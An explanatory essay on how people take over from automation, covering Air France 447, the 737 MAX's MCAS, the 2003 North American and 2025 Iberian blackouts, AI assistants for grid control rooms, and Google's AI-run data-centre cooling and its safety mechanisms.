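On 1 June 2009 an A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, leaving two copilots at the controls. The copilot flying the plane, in the right seat, had 2,936 flying hours, 807 of them on this type of aircraft. The copilot in the left seat had 6,547 flying hours in total.

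Ice crystals then probably blocked the probes. A blocked probe senses too little pressure, so the calculated speed drops sharply. In the BEA's worked example, an aircraft flying at 272 knots displays a speed of 97 knots. The blockage usually clears after a minute or two.

| Minutes and seconds after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The autopilot disconnects, followed by the autothrust. The control law changes from normal to alternate 2. The right-hand copilot takes the controls and raises the nose. Within seconds the stall warning sounds twice, briefly. |
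| 0:11 | The left-hand copilot announces that they have lost the speeds, and mentions alternate law. The nose is rising towards 11 degrees. |
| 0:31 | The left-hand speed display recovers and reads 223 knots, about 50 less than at the start. |
| 0:46 | The stall warning starts again and continues for 54 seconds. The pilot flying selects take-off thrust and raises the nose. |
| 1:37 | The captain returns. Seconds later the warning stops. The aircraft is at about 35,000 feet, falling at 10,000 feet a minute, with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. |
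| About 2:12 | The pilot flying lowers the nose. The speed readings return, and so does the stall warning. |
| 4:23 | The aircraft hits the sea with its nose 16 degrees up. Everyone on board dies. |

The aircraft was flyable when the autopilot disconnected. BEA simulated the first 49 seconds after the disconnection and found that, without pilot input, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left but its pitch and altitude would have changed little. The pilot's inputs caused the climb. His colleague noticed it and asked him several times to descend, which worked briefly. About 44 seconds after the disconnection, the aircraft's pitch was only a little above 6 degrees and its angle of attack was below 5 degrees. Two seconds later the long stall warning began, and the pilot flying pulled the nose up again.

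The change of control law made this possible. Pulling the stick back still requested a load factor, but the computers no longer kept the angle of attack below the stall. Pushing the stick sideways now moved the control surfaces directly instead of requesting a rate of roll, and the pilot moved it almost from stop to stop. Meanwhile, the computers were adjusting the horizontal stabilizer, the large tail surface that sets the aircraft's balance between nose-up and nose-down. It went from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute and stayed there until the end of the flight. The valve on the leaking tank opened gradually in much the same way, as a lower layer adjusted to meet a steady demand from the layer above.

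The left-hand copilot had read the new control law off the screen, but according to the BEA, neither copilot recognised the approaching stall, and nobody diagnosed it once the aircraft had stalled.

### The stall warning and the other displays

The stall warning was right nearly every time it sounded, but it was a poor guide for the pilots. The first two warnings each lasted less than a second. They should have lasted longer, but the iced probes gave a false reading of the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound, which raised the angle of attack at which the warning triggers. A pilot could easily have mistaken such short warnings for a side effect of the loss of airspeed readings.

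The stall warning's long silence later on had a different cause. If all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and the warning switches off. Engineers included this rule because the sensors need enough airflow to work and could otherwise set off false warnings. The measured speeds fell that low in the deep stall, so the warning stopped when the stall was at its worst and came back when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. Anyone using the warning to judge their control inputs would have concluded that lowering the nose caused the problem. BEA counted ten more activations of the warning before the impact.

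The A330 did not display the angle of attack. The crew had left the flight director on, and its bars disappeared and reappeared as the airspeed readings were lost and returned. For most of the 54-second stall warning, the bars directed the pilot to climb at 1,400 feet a minute. The crew never started the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which begins with switching off the autopilot, autothrust and flight director, and then setting a known pitch and thrust from a table.

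As a possible explanation, BEA also cites research in which people under a heavy workload failed to register rare sounds that contradicted what they could see. The recordings can't establish whether the copilots heard the warning and disbelieved it or never took it in.

Reports from seventeen similar events suggest that the Air France crew's difficulty in understanding what was happening was typical, though their sustained climb was unusual. The other crews rarely used the procedure, and many who noticed a stall warning thought it inconsistent with the situation. In one comparable event, both pilots raised the nose when the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft's angle of attack reached 10 degrees, but its altitude changed by less than 600 feet and they recovered.

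### The 737 MAX and MCAS

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than its predecessor's, and they tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. To help counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically moves the stabilizer to lower the nose. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, reviewed the certification of MCAS after two 737 MAX crashes. Its report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), relies on the preliminary accident reports.

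MCAS worked only with the autopilot off and the flaps retracted. When either of the two angle-of-attack sensors read above a threshold, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down, then moved it back once the reading fell. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on the control wheel. But if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later, and a broken sensor could keep the reading high for the whole flight.

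This happened on Lion Air flight 610 on 29 October 2018. The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. As the aircraft lifted off, the captain's stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started, and the left and right displays showed different speeds and altitudes. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, and MCAS pushed it down again. MCAS paused for nearly two minutes while the flaps were extended. The cycle then repeated more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few inputs. The aircraft hit the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off, according to *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*, a report by the ATSB, the Australian investigators who assisted the inquiry. All 189 people on board died.

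A different crew had encountered the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight and landed it. After the stabilizer had moved automatically several times, the captain flipped the two cutout switches that disconnect its electric motor. When he switched the motor back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he switched the motor off again and trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. He told an engineer about the alerts, but Lion Air's maintenance crews did not find the miscalibrated sensor.

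So the pilots had a working means of stopping MCAS but no description of the system. The Phnom Penh Post's *Damning report issued Lion Air crash* quotes the finding of Indonesia's investigators that the flight manual and crew training contained no information about MCAS. According to AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019), the investigators also found that nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly when the system malfunctioned.

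In November 2018 the FAA ordered an addition to the manual that described the repeated nose-down movements a faulty sensor could cause and told pilots to turn the cutout switches off and leave them off. Four months later, on 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read 59 degrees higher than the right. The crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but by then the stabilizer was so far nose-down that they had to keep pulling on the column to hold the aircraft level. About half a minute before impact, the flight data show two short electric trim inputs, so the switches were probably back on. Five seconds later the stabilizer moved nose-down again. All 157 people on board died.

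Knowing about the switches was not enough for the Ethiopian crew, because the remedy worked well only if they used it early or restored the trim first.

### The pilot in the safety analysis

Boeing rated the hazard of MCAS moving the stabilizer when it should not as "major", which ranks below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". Following FAA guidance, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement, counter it with the normal controls and take "immediate action" to trim away the extra force on the column. It also assumed that if the movement continued, they would recognise a runaway stabilizer and follow the procedure for it, which includes using the cutout switches.

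Engineers had pilots try this in a simulator and moved the stabilizer as MCAS would have, but did not simulate a failed sensor. The test pilots therefore dealt with a turning trim wheel and a heavy column, but not with the stick shaker or the speed and altitude alerts that the accident crews faced at the same time.

The NTSB's account gives no assumed reaction time in seconds. The Ethiopian captain began trimming quickly, about three seconds after the first automatic movement ended, although he reversed only part of it. The Lion Air crew also trimmed against the movements repeatedly. Both crews therefore carried out the first half of the assumed response, but none of the three crews, including the one that landed safely, went straight on to the runaway-stabilizer procedure. Boeing's analysis treated working out why the movement kept coming back as an easy next step after countering it.

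NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said the crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed they would". The NTSB recommended that manufacturers assess how all the alerts from a failure affect pilots' responses, and that the FAA develop proper methods for testing assumptions about pilots. It also asked for standards for displays that point pilots to the most urgent action. Its concerns extended to other airliners, whose manufacturers may have made similar assumptions.

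In a 2019 statement, Boeing said the redesigned MCAS would activate only if both sensors agreed, would act only once in response to an erroneous reading, and could always be overpowered by pilots using the control column. Boeing also promised new manuals and training. The software changes make safety depend less on the pilots' diagnosis, since pilots who don't work out what MCAS is doing can still hold the nose up.

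### A takeover without understanding and a layer nobody mentioned

Faulty sensor readings started all of these accidents, but the computers handled them in opposite ways. On the Airbus, the computers compared three readings, rejected them and handed control to the two copilots, who had been monitoring a routine cruise and were in effect the fallback controller. The copilots knew they had taken over, and the controls worked, but they did not understand the situation well enough to use them correctly. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they had causal power at first but lacked epistemic access, and once the stall had developed they were losing causal power too.

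On the 737 MAX, MCAS operated only when the autopilot was off and the pilots were flying by hand, so they could not stop it by switching off the autopilot, the usual way to get rid of unwanted automation. MCAS could also move the stabilizer further in total than the limit on a single activation. If a pilot only partly countered one movement, a second could soon add to it.

MCAS was a conventional function whose rule fits into a short paragraph. The Lion Air pilots did not know the rule because the manual left it out, not because no one could inspect how MCAS worked.

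### Experiments on monitoring and takeover

Accident investigators study flights that ended badly, so their findings cannot show whether automation generally makes people worse at taking over. The 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which Jamieson and Skraaning later re-examined, addressed this question.

In each experiment, people had worked with at least two degrees of automation. At a higher degree, the machine did more of a given function or took on later functions, such as choosing the action. The researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by results, then calculated how well the two rankings matched. A value of +1 means the measured quantity always rose with the degree of automation, −1 means it always fell, and 0 means there was no consistent pattern.

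| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation helped when it worked but did more harm when it failed. The researchers named this the lumberjack effect, since a taller tree has farther to fall. The measure of awareness included the typical errors of automation bias, which are missing a problem because the automation did not flag it and following its advice when the advice was wrong. The result for awareness only just reached statistical significance, and the result for workload was borderline.

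The most useful finding for a designer comes from six experiments that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also selects an action. Automation that selected an action was associated with better routine performance (a correlation of +0.68) but worse manual performance after a failure (−0.90). The second figure is not decisive, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure. The researchers suggest that choosing actions keeps people aware of the situation, so they advise leaving people some of the choices where it matters that they can take over.

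The main dispute is whether the lumberjack effect holds for professional operators, since few of the 18 experiments had used any. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested expert operators in a full-scope simulator and did not find the effect. Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the simulation, the measures and the results were too weak to show that the effect was absent. Three of these four researchers had worked on the meta-analysis.

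Jamieson and Skraaning also object more generally that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways nobody can deduce from laboratory results, so researchers should study complex work directly and draw design principles from it. If they are right, more experiments with students would not help much. Still, one simulator study that fails to find an effect cannot show that there is none, particularly for a takeover like Air France 447's, where the pilots had to act within seconds. The meta-analysis also does not cover the 737 MAX very well, because its figure for failures comes from automation that stopped working, whereas MCAS kept working on a false reading.

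Studies of partly automated driving show a similar disagreement. Some found that it left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload, and others found about the same workload as in manual driving (Vasta and Biondi, 2025, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*).

### How much practice pilots get

Bainbridge expected manual skill to fade with disuse, and long-haul flying offers little chance to use it. The Air France pilot who was flying had logged 191 hours in the previous three months, with 8 take-offs and 7 landings, about one of each per 25 hours. His colleague had flown the outward leg to Rio partly to keep his qualification valid. BEA did not measure whether either man's manual skill had declined.

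The pilots needed more than skill with the stick. The BEA distinguishes reflexes, which a pilot can perform without interpreting the situation, from rules, which a pilot must first recognise as applicable. A pilot who has neither must reason from experience, which is slow and takes a lot of attention. Pilots therefore need to rehearse immediate emergency actions until they become reflexes.

All three Air France pilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed in the 2008–2009 training season. Over the Atlantic, the left-hand copilot announced the loss of airspeed readings within 11 seconds, but the crew did not connect it with the procedure for unreliable airspeed. An exercise called "flight with doubtful airspeed" may not train pilots to make that connection very well, because they already know from the title which problem they will face.

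## The electricity control room: blackouts and AI assistants

Nobody can run an electricity grid by hand the way a pilot can fly a plane with the autopilot off, because generation has to match demand at every moment and some faults need a response within a tenth of a second. So the operators of a transmission grid, the high-voltage network that carries power between regions, leave the fastest decisions to machines and make the ones that can wait a few minutes.

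### Relays, frequency control and people

| Time available | What or who acts | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.1 seconds | Protective relays | Disconnect a line that has a short circuit |
| Seconds | Automatic generation control | Raises or lowers the output of power stations to hold the frequency |
| Minutes | Operators | Change the routes the power takes, adjust generation, cut off customers |

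A common type of relay measures the voltage *V* and the current *I* at the end of a line and calculates *Z* = *V*/*I*. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so *Z* drops, and if it drops far enough the relay opens a circuit breaker. The relay is an interlock, like the float switch on the water tank. Unlike the float switch, which only stops its own pump, a relay that disconnects a line shifts that line's power onto the neighbouring lines.

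The grid's frequency should be 60 cycles per second in North America and 50 in Europe. It falls when demand exceeds generation. Every few seconds, a control computer works out how far its region is from balance and sends new setpoints to the power stations:

area control error = (actual exports − scheduled exports) + *B* × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

*B* is the number of megawatts (MW) that correspond to one cycle per second. Suppose *B* is 1,000, the region exports 50 MW too little and the frequency is 0.02 cycles per second too low. The error is −50 − 20 = −70 MW, so the power stations have to produce 70 MW more.

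Grid operators follow the N-1 criterion, which requires that the loss of any single line or generator not overload the rest. For example, suppose three identical lines, each with a capacity of 100 MW, carry a total of 180 MW. If one fails, the other two carry 90 MW each, which is safe. But if a second line then failed, the last would have to carry all 180 MW, so operators must cut the total to 100 MW before that happens. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), North American operators had at most 30 minutes to do this.

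### The state estimator

A control room receives thousands of measurements, and some of them are wrong, late or missing. A state estimator is a program that looks for the state of the network, mainly the voltages at every substation, that fits the measurements best. It usually does this by minimising a sum with one term for each measurement:

((measured value − value the model predicts) / typical error of the meter)²

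Suppose one line brings power into a substation and two lines take it out. The meters read 100 MW in, and 60 and 43 out, but 103 MW can't leave if only 100 arrive. If the meters are equally reliable, the best fit is 101 in, and 59 and 42 out.

The program also needs accurate data on which lines are in service. Suppose two identical lines connect the same two substations and one has failed, but the model still includes it. The meters read 100 MW on the working line and 0 on the failed one. In the model, identical lines share the power equally, so the best fit is 50 MW on each, which is wrong by 50 MW for both. The estimator then reports a large mismatch or finds no solution.

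Operators use the result for contingency analysis, in which another program removes each important line or generator from the model in turn and calculates which other lines would overload. If the state estimator fails, operators lose this early warning as well.

### The blackout of 14 August 2003

The 2003 blackout cut power to an estimated 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. It began in Ohio, in the area served by the utility FirstEnergy. A separate organisation, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), oversaw the reliability of FirstEnergy's grid and several others.

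| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:15 | MISO's state estimator reports a large mismatch because the model has a failed line in service. |
| Shortly after 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software stalls. |
| 14:41 and 14:54 | The server that runs the alarms fails, and then its backup. |
| 15:05 | A 345-kilovolt line touches a tree and disconnects. It is carrying 44 percent of its rated load. |
| 15:32 | A second line does the same at 88 percent. |
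| 15:41 | A third line does the same at 93 percent of its emergency rating. |
| 15:42 | A FirstEnergy operator tells the IT staff that the computers have stopped updating. |
| 16:05:57 | The Sammis-Star line disconnects and the cascade begins. |
| 16:13 | More than 508 generating units have shut down. |

Whereas the operators at Milford Haven had far too many alarms, FirstEnergy's operators had none for about an hour and a half, and they took the silence to mean that the grid was fine. The task force found that the alarm program had got stuck on a single alarm while new data piled up behind it. When the main server failed, the stuck program moved to the backup and apparently brought that down too. The screens normally refreshed within three seconds, but at times they took as long as 59 seconds.

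The software had no alarm for its own failure. The servers paged the IT staff, who restarted the main server by 15:08 and saw from its diagnostics that every program was running. The alarms were still frozen, but the IT staff did not ask the control room whether they worked.

Meanwhile, the operators received several warnings by telephone. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility, American Electric Power, asked about a line that had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy's operator reported seeing no sign of this. American Electric Power called again at 15:19 and got the same answer, because there had been no alarms. At about 15:35 an operator at a nuclear plant reported voltage spikes and said, "I know something ain't right." The FirstEnergy operators began to suspect a problem, but thought it was on somebody else's system.

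FirstEnergy's computers were still collecting correct measurements and sending them to MISO and American Electric Power throughout the afternoon. An operator who knew that the alarms had failed could have checked the screens by hand. But FirstEnergy had no map board showing which lines were in service, and the operators rarely shared what callers had told them.

MISO could not make up for this. Its analyst had fixed the first mismatch by about 13:00, but he had switched off the state estimator's automatic runs to work on it and forgot to switch them back on before lunch. Somebody noticed at about 14:40. By then another line had failed, and the model did not include that failure either. At 15:09 an operator wrongly told the engineer that this line was in service, so the estimator did not produce a good result until 15:41. It was back in full automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before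 the cascade.

### The chances to shed load

The operators' last resort was to shed load, or cut off some customers to save the rest of the grid. The task force used a computer model to test whether cuts of 500 and 1,000 MW in the Cleveland-Akron area before 15:41 would have worked. These might not have saved the third line, which was already hitting a tree, but they would have prevented the loss of Sammis-Star. Later, the necessary cut grew to 1,500 MW, about an eighth of the load FirstEnergy had been serving at 15:00. The task force concluded that a cut of this size before 16:05:57 could have averted the blackout.

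FirstEnergy's operators had the authority to shed load and, under the industry's rules, the duty to do so. They began to understand the situation at about 15:45, which left them some 20 minutes. They probably could not have shed 1,500 MW in that time, even if they had decided to at once. The company had no automatic load shedding and could disconnect few customers remotely. Its emergency plan was meant for shortages of electricity and relied on sending people out to operate switches. The operators had never practised such an emergency on a simulator. They lacked epistemic access for most of the afternoon, and once they gained it, they may not have had the causal power to shed enough load in time.

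After 16:05:57 the operators could do nothing. The Sammis-Star line was carrying more than 120 percent of its rated load at a low voltage, which produced a value of *Z* that its relay could not distinguish from that of a fault. The relay opened the line although there was no short circuit. This overloaded other lines, whose relays opened them in turn. Each relay was protecting its own equipment, but together they spread the blackout. The task force states that people cannot stop such a cascade once it has started.

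The task force recommended better real-time tools and training, as well as protection from liability and retaliation for operators who shed load under approved guidelines. The protection addresses what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions, because an operator who expects punishment for blacking out part of a city has a reason to wait.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Spain and Portugal, by contrast, lost power because their grid's voltage rose too high. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes this as the first blackout of its kind in Europe.

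Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which is energy that moves back and forth between the electric and magnetic fields of the equipment. A surplus of reactive power raises the voltage. Lines absorb reactive power when heavily loaded and produce it when lightly loaded, so a lightly loaded grid tends towards high voltage. To lower the voltage, operators can connect shunt reactors (large coils that absorb reactive power) or have power stations absorb more.

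| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 10:30 | The voltage in Spain starts to vary noticeably. |
| From about 12:03 | Power and voltage swing back and forth across the grid in two episodes. Operators dampen the swings. |
| 12:32 | About 58 percent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity is connected. |
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects in Granada. |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz. |
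| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects across five provinces. |
| 12:33:19 | The frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal lose synchronism with the rest of Europe. |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco have disconnected. |

Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* puts the second episode of swings at 12:19 to 12:22. The operators followed a protocol that the French and Spanish grid companies had agreed on, and it worked, but it also reduced the power flowing through the lines, which raised the voltage. The voltage had at times been low during the swings, so the operators had disconnected some shunt reactors. According to Power Magazine, they needed the reactors again only minutes later.

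Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt grid, compared with 420 in Portugal. Generators disconnect to prevent damage not far above the Spanish limit, so the voltage had little room to rise. The first generators to disconnect had been absorbing reactive power, so losing them raised the voltage further, which disconnected more generators.

Most of the equipment that could have stopped this was manual, slow or unresponsive.

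| Equipment | How it works | On 28 April |
|---|---|---|
| Shunt reactors | Operators connect them by hand | Operators had no time to connect the remaining 42 percent |
| Transformers that adjust the voltage | Automatic, but they wait and ignore small deviations to avoid unnecessary operation | Too slow |
| Conventional power stations | Automatic at some plants | Some absorbed less reactive power than the rules required |
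| Wind and solar plants | Reactive power stays in a fixed ratio to output | No response to the voltage |

The fixed ratio made things worse. Suppose a solar plant produces 100 MW and absorbs 20 units of reactive power. If its output drops to 50 MW, it absorbs only 10 units, which raises the voltage even when it is already high.

The details on transformers come from a presentation by EPRG (2026), an energy policy research group at the University of Cambridge. According to the presentation, only ten conventional plants were providing dynamic voltage support, and few of them were in the south, where the disconnections began. The presentation also says that power stations faced no penalty for failing to deliver that support.

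### What people could still do

Only 24 seconds passed between the first disconnection and the separation from France. In that time, an operator would have had to notice the voltage rise, recognise its cause, pick the right reactors and connect them. ENTSO-E found that manual switching took too long, which a better display would not have changed.

The automatic load shedding that FirstEnergy had lacked did operate in Spain and Portugal, but it could not stop a blackout caused by high voltage. Customers' equipment absorbs reactive power, so cutting customers off can raise the voltage further.

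The time for people to act usefully was before 12:32. According to pv magazine, ENTSO-E's report found that the operators had no real-time display of the gap between the reactive power the grid required and what the generators supplied. With such a display, the operators might have seen earlier that the power stations were falling short and that they should keep more reactors connected or bring in another plant. The missing display resembles the missing water balance on the leaking tank, but it is less certain to have helped, because the operators also needed to control the swings, which at times required the opposite adjustment.

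UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the final report's finding that much more inertia would still not have kept the grid in step with the rest of Europe. Inertia is the energy stored in heavy spinning generators, which slows changes in frequency, and some commentators blamed the blackout on a lack of it. The panel recommends more dynamic voltage control and automatic defences that can handle fast voltage changes. EPRG reports that Spain's grid operator has begun to authorise renewable plants to control voltage. These changes leave voltage control in the last minute before a blackout to automatic systems, which seems right because people could not have done it.

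### Learning to Run a Power Network

Operators handle problems that are too slow for automatic systems, which act within seconds, and too fast for planners, who have hours. They choose among a huge number of possible actions, mostly by experience. Since 2019, the French grid operator RTE and its partners have run competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network to find out whether a controller trained with machine learning could make these choices.

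Contestants submit a program, which the organisers call an agent. It runs a simulated grid in five-minute steps, usually for days or weeks at a time. At each step it receives the line flows, the power stations' output and the demand. It can then connect or disconnect lines, change the output of power stations or rearrange the connections inside a substation. A line that stays overloaded disconnects after a few steps, and the run ends if customers lose their supply. In some rounds the simulator also disconnects lines at awkward moments to imitate an attack or a storm.

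Rearranging a substation costs almost nothing and can move power from an overloaded line to one with spare capacity, but there are many possible arrangements. Each line, generator or customer at a substation can connect to one of two metal bars, so *n* connections can be arranged in 2ⁿ ways, or 2ⁿ⁻¹ if swapping the two bars makes no difference. By the second count, ten connections give 512 arrangements at a single substation, and the actions at different substations affect each other.

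One 2020 round used a grid with 36 substations, and the winning agent's developers reported that it avoided a blackout in every test scenario. A national grid is much larger. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, a perspective article by Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), says that reinforcement learning struggles with large networks.

Agents in the 2021 competition were also supposed to warn an operator in advance when they had little confidence in their own actions. An agent can do this by simulating its most promising actions over the next few steps. If even the best action leaves a power line above its limit, the agent alerts the operator and shows where the problem is. The operator can understand the predicted overload without knowing how the neural network chose the action.

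An agent could raise alerts constantly as a precaution, so the organisers gave each one an attention budget, and every alert used some of it. The budget is important because real failures are rare. A day has 288 five-minute steps. If an agent really needs help once in 100 days and raises a false alert in only 1 percent of steps, it will send about 288 false alerts for every genuine one, and operators will soon learn to ignore its alerts.

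The competition used an attention budget in place of a human operator, so it could test whether alerts came at the right moment but not whether an operator could take over from the agent. Alerts give operators more time to take over, but not the practice that Bainbridge thought they needed.

### An assistant for grids, railways and air traffic

AI4REALNET is a European project that develops AI assistants for the control rooms of electricity grids, railways and air traffic. Its partners include RTE, the grid operator TenneT, and the Swiss and German railways. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes how the project divides the work between the assistant and the operator. The assistant examines the current situation, predicts problems and helps the operator compare responses. The operator decides and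 gives feedback, which the assistant is supposed to learn from. Other parts of the framework monitor the assistant's behaviour for anomalies and check decisions against regulations.

The framework is also meant to preserve the operator's knowledge. An assistant can explain its advice, let the operator explore alternatives, require the operator to contribute, or point out patterns in the operator's decisions that they might not have noticed. Requiring a contribution would keep the operator in practice, but it takes time, which an operator in an emergency may not have.

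Mussi and colleagues describe how to calculate that time. Every decision has a "Last Time To Decide", which is the deadline minus the time the action needs to take effect. If an overloaded line will disconnect in 15 minutes and a power station needs 10 to reduce its output, the operator has 5 minutes to decide. An alert that arrives after 6 minutes is too late for that action, although a faster action may still be available. For the last 24 seconds in Spain, the result is negative for any reactor that takes longer than that to switch manually.

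The three industries differ in how much they might automate. Railways are considering systems that reschedule trains by themselves while supervisors adjust the priorities, and others in which a dispatcher and an assistant work out a new schedule together. In air traffic control, supervisors still decide when to split a region of airspace between two controllers, using information they have to collect from several tools.

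GridOptions is the closest the framework comes to a test with real operators. Leyli-abadi and colleagues call it the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room. It offers a range of options, with evidence for and against each, instead of a single recommendation to accept or reject. This should make operators less likely to follow it blindly or dismiss it out of hand. Its installation in a control room shows that it can fit into the work, but not that operators make better decisions with it.

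Grid operators have one advantage over most people who supervise a learned model. They already check their own ideas in a simulation before acting, and they can check an assistant's proposals the same way. The simulation uses the laws of electricity to calculate what happens when a line opens, so an operator can reject a bad proposal without understanding the neural network that made it. But the check is only as accurate as the grid data it starts from. On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, MISO's model still included a line that had failed, and a simulation based on it could have shown an action to be safe when the real grid would not have withstood it.

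### RAND's simulations of a mixed grid

An operator can check the proposals of their own AI assistant, but not those of the assistant in the next control room. RAND, a US research organisation, studied what happens when only some grid operators have AI. Its researchers ran thousands of simulations of a working grid and gradually increased the number of operators with AI.

The grid performed well at first, but its overall performance began to slip once the number of operators with AI reached a "critical mass". RAND attributes this to operators with AI choosing from a much wider range of actions. The operators without it could not make sense of these unexpected moves and struggled to respond as the grid's performance began to fluctuate.

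RAND's summary doesn't give the size of the decline or the number of operators at which it began, so it is hard to tell whether the effect would be a nuisance or a danger on a real grid. The operators were also simulated, so the result depends on how the researchers programmed them to react to surprises. Real operators telephone each other, although repeated calls on the day of the 2003 blackout didn't help them much. A shared rule about announcing unusual actions might reduce the problem. The finding comes from a working paper and is best read as a reason to test assistants on several connected control rooms at once.

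RAND found more encouraging results for AI used by electricity customers. In a model of one very cold week in Europe, software that managed heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10 percent. Software that moved demand to cheaper hours also improved reserves but had little effect on prices. RAND still recommends that companies test AI in a protected environment before connecting it to the grid, and that regulators require them to report where they use it.

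### What Nordic operators think

*Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools* (Svensson, Borell and Osvalder, 2026) reports on a questionnaire sent to grid operators in the Nordic countries. Respondents said they have to do more active balancing as generation becomes more volatile. They regarded automation as essential but were concerned about its reliability, about stress and about the skills they would need. Outdated systems and too many tools had made some of them hesitant about new ones.

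Only 15 operators replied. If 10 of 15 randomly chosen operators agreed with a statement, the true share among all operators could easily be between 40 and 85 percent, and people who choose to answer a questionnaire are not a random sample. The survey is therefore better for identifying concerns than for measuring how common they are. The complaint about too many tools is relevant to anyone designing an assistant, because an operator who already watches several screens may not look at another one when it matters.

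## Data-centre cooling run by neural networks at Google

In 2016, operators of Google's data centres decided whether to act on an AI's advice about their cooling equipment, as operators of electricity grids still do with AI assistants. The data-centre operators soon asked for a program that would make the adjustments itself.

The servers in a data centre turn electricity into heat. Air handlers blow cool air past the servers and pass the heat to water, which chillers (large refrigeration machines) and outdoor cooling towers then cool. Each machine has a local controller that holds a setpoint, like the loop on the water tank. Choosing the setpoints is harder. According to Google (2016), the machines affect each other in ways that formulas and intuition often miss, nobody can write rules for every operating condition, and settings that suit one site may not suit another.

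### From recommendations to direct control

The first system, which Google developed with its AI company DeepMind, only gave advice. Engineers trained a group of neural networks on records from thousands of sensors to predict a site's energy efficiency. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so the program could check whether a recommended setting would take the site outside its limits. Operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out.

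Google reported that this cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40 percent, and the "overhead" in power usage effectiveness (PUE) by 15 percent. PUE is the building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. At a site with a PUE of 1.20, cooling, electrical losses and other overhead take 0.20 units of energy for every unit the computers use. Cutting this overhead by 15 percent brings the PUE down to 1.17. Accounts of the system often misreport this figure. For example, Data Centre Magazine (2026) reports a 15 percent improvement in the PUE itself, which would bring the same site to 1.02 and eliminate nearly all its overhead.

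The public evidence for the 40 percent reduction in cooling energy was limited. Google published a graph of one typical day of testing, with the recommendations switched on and off, and described the reduction both as a maximum and as a consistent result.

Gamble and Gao (2018) report in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the advice had taught operators some new practices, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines. But the operators found that carrying it out took too much effort and supervision, and they wanted to know whether they could get similar savings without doing it by hand. At the later system's pace of one decision every five minutes, an operator would have to check and enter 288 sets of settings a day.

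In the 2018 system, a program in Google's cloud receives a snapshot of the sensor readings every five minutes. Its neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The program picks the combination with the lowest predicted energy use that satisfies the safety limits and sends it to the data centre, where the local control system checks and applies it. On Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, the earlier system's advice was at about level 4, and direct control is at level 7 or above.

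### The eight safety mechanisms

Gamble and Gao list eight mechanisms meant to keep the system safe. These involve two control layers, the cloud program and the local control system below it, and the operators who supervise both. They don't specify the layer for every mechanism, so the positions of the monitor, the failover and the smooth transfer in this table are inferred from what each one has to do.

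| Mechanism | Layer | What the operator can change |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation: the program discards actions it has low confidence in | Cloud program | Nothing, as far as Gamble and Gao describe |
| Two-layer verification: each layer checks an action against its own list of limits | Cloud program, then local control system | The limits |
| Constant communication between the cloud and the site | The link between the layers | Nothing |
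| Continuous monitoring for broken limits | Probably the local control system | The limits |
| Automatic failover to a neutral state if the program breaks a limit | Probably the local control system | The limits that trigger it |
| Smooth transfer, so that a failover does not change the settings suddenly | Probably the local control system | Nothing |
| Conventional rules as a backup | Local control system | When to go back to them |
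| Human override | The operator, above both layers | Any action, at any time |

The operators can influence the program in two ways, by setting limits beforehand and by leaving AI control whenever they like. Checking every action twice protects the site if the cloud program has a bug or a message arrives garbled, but not if a limit is missing from both lists.

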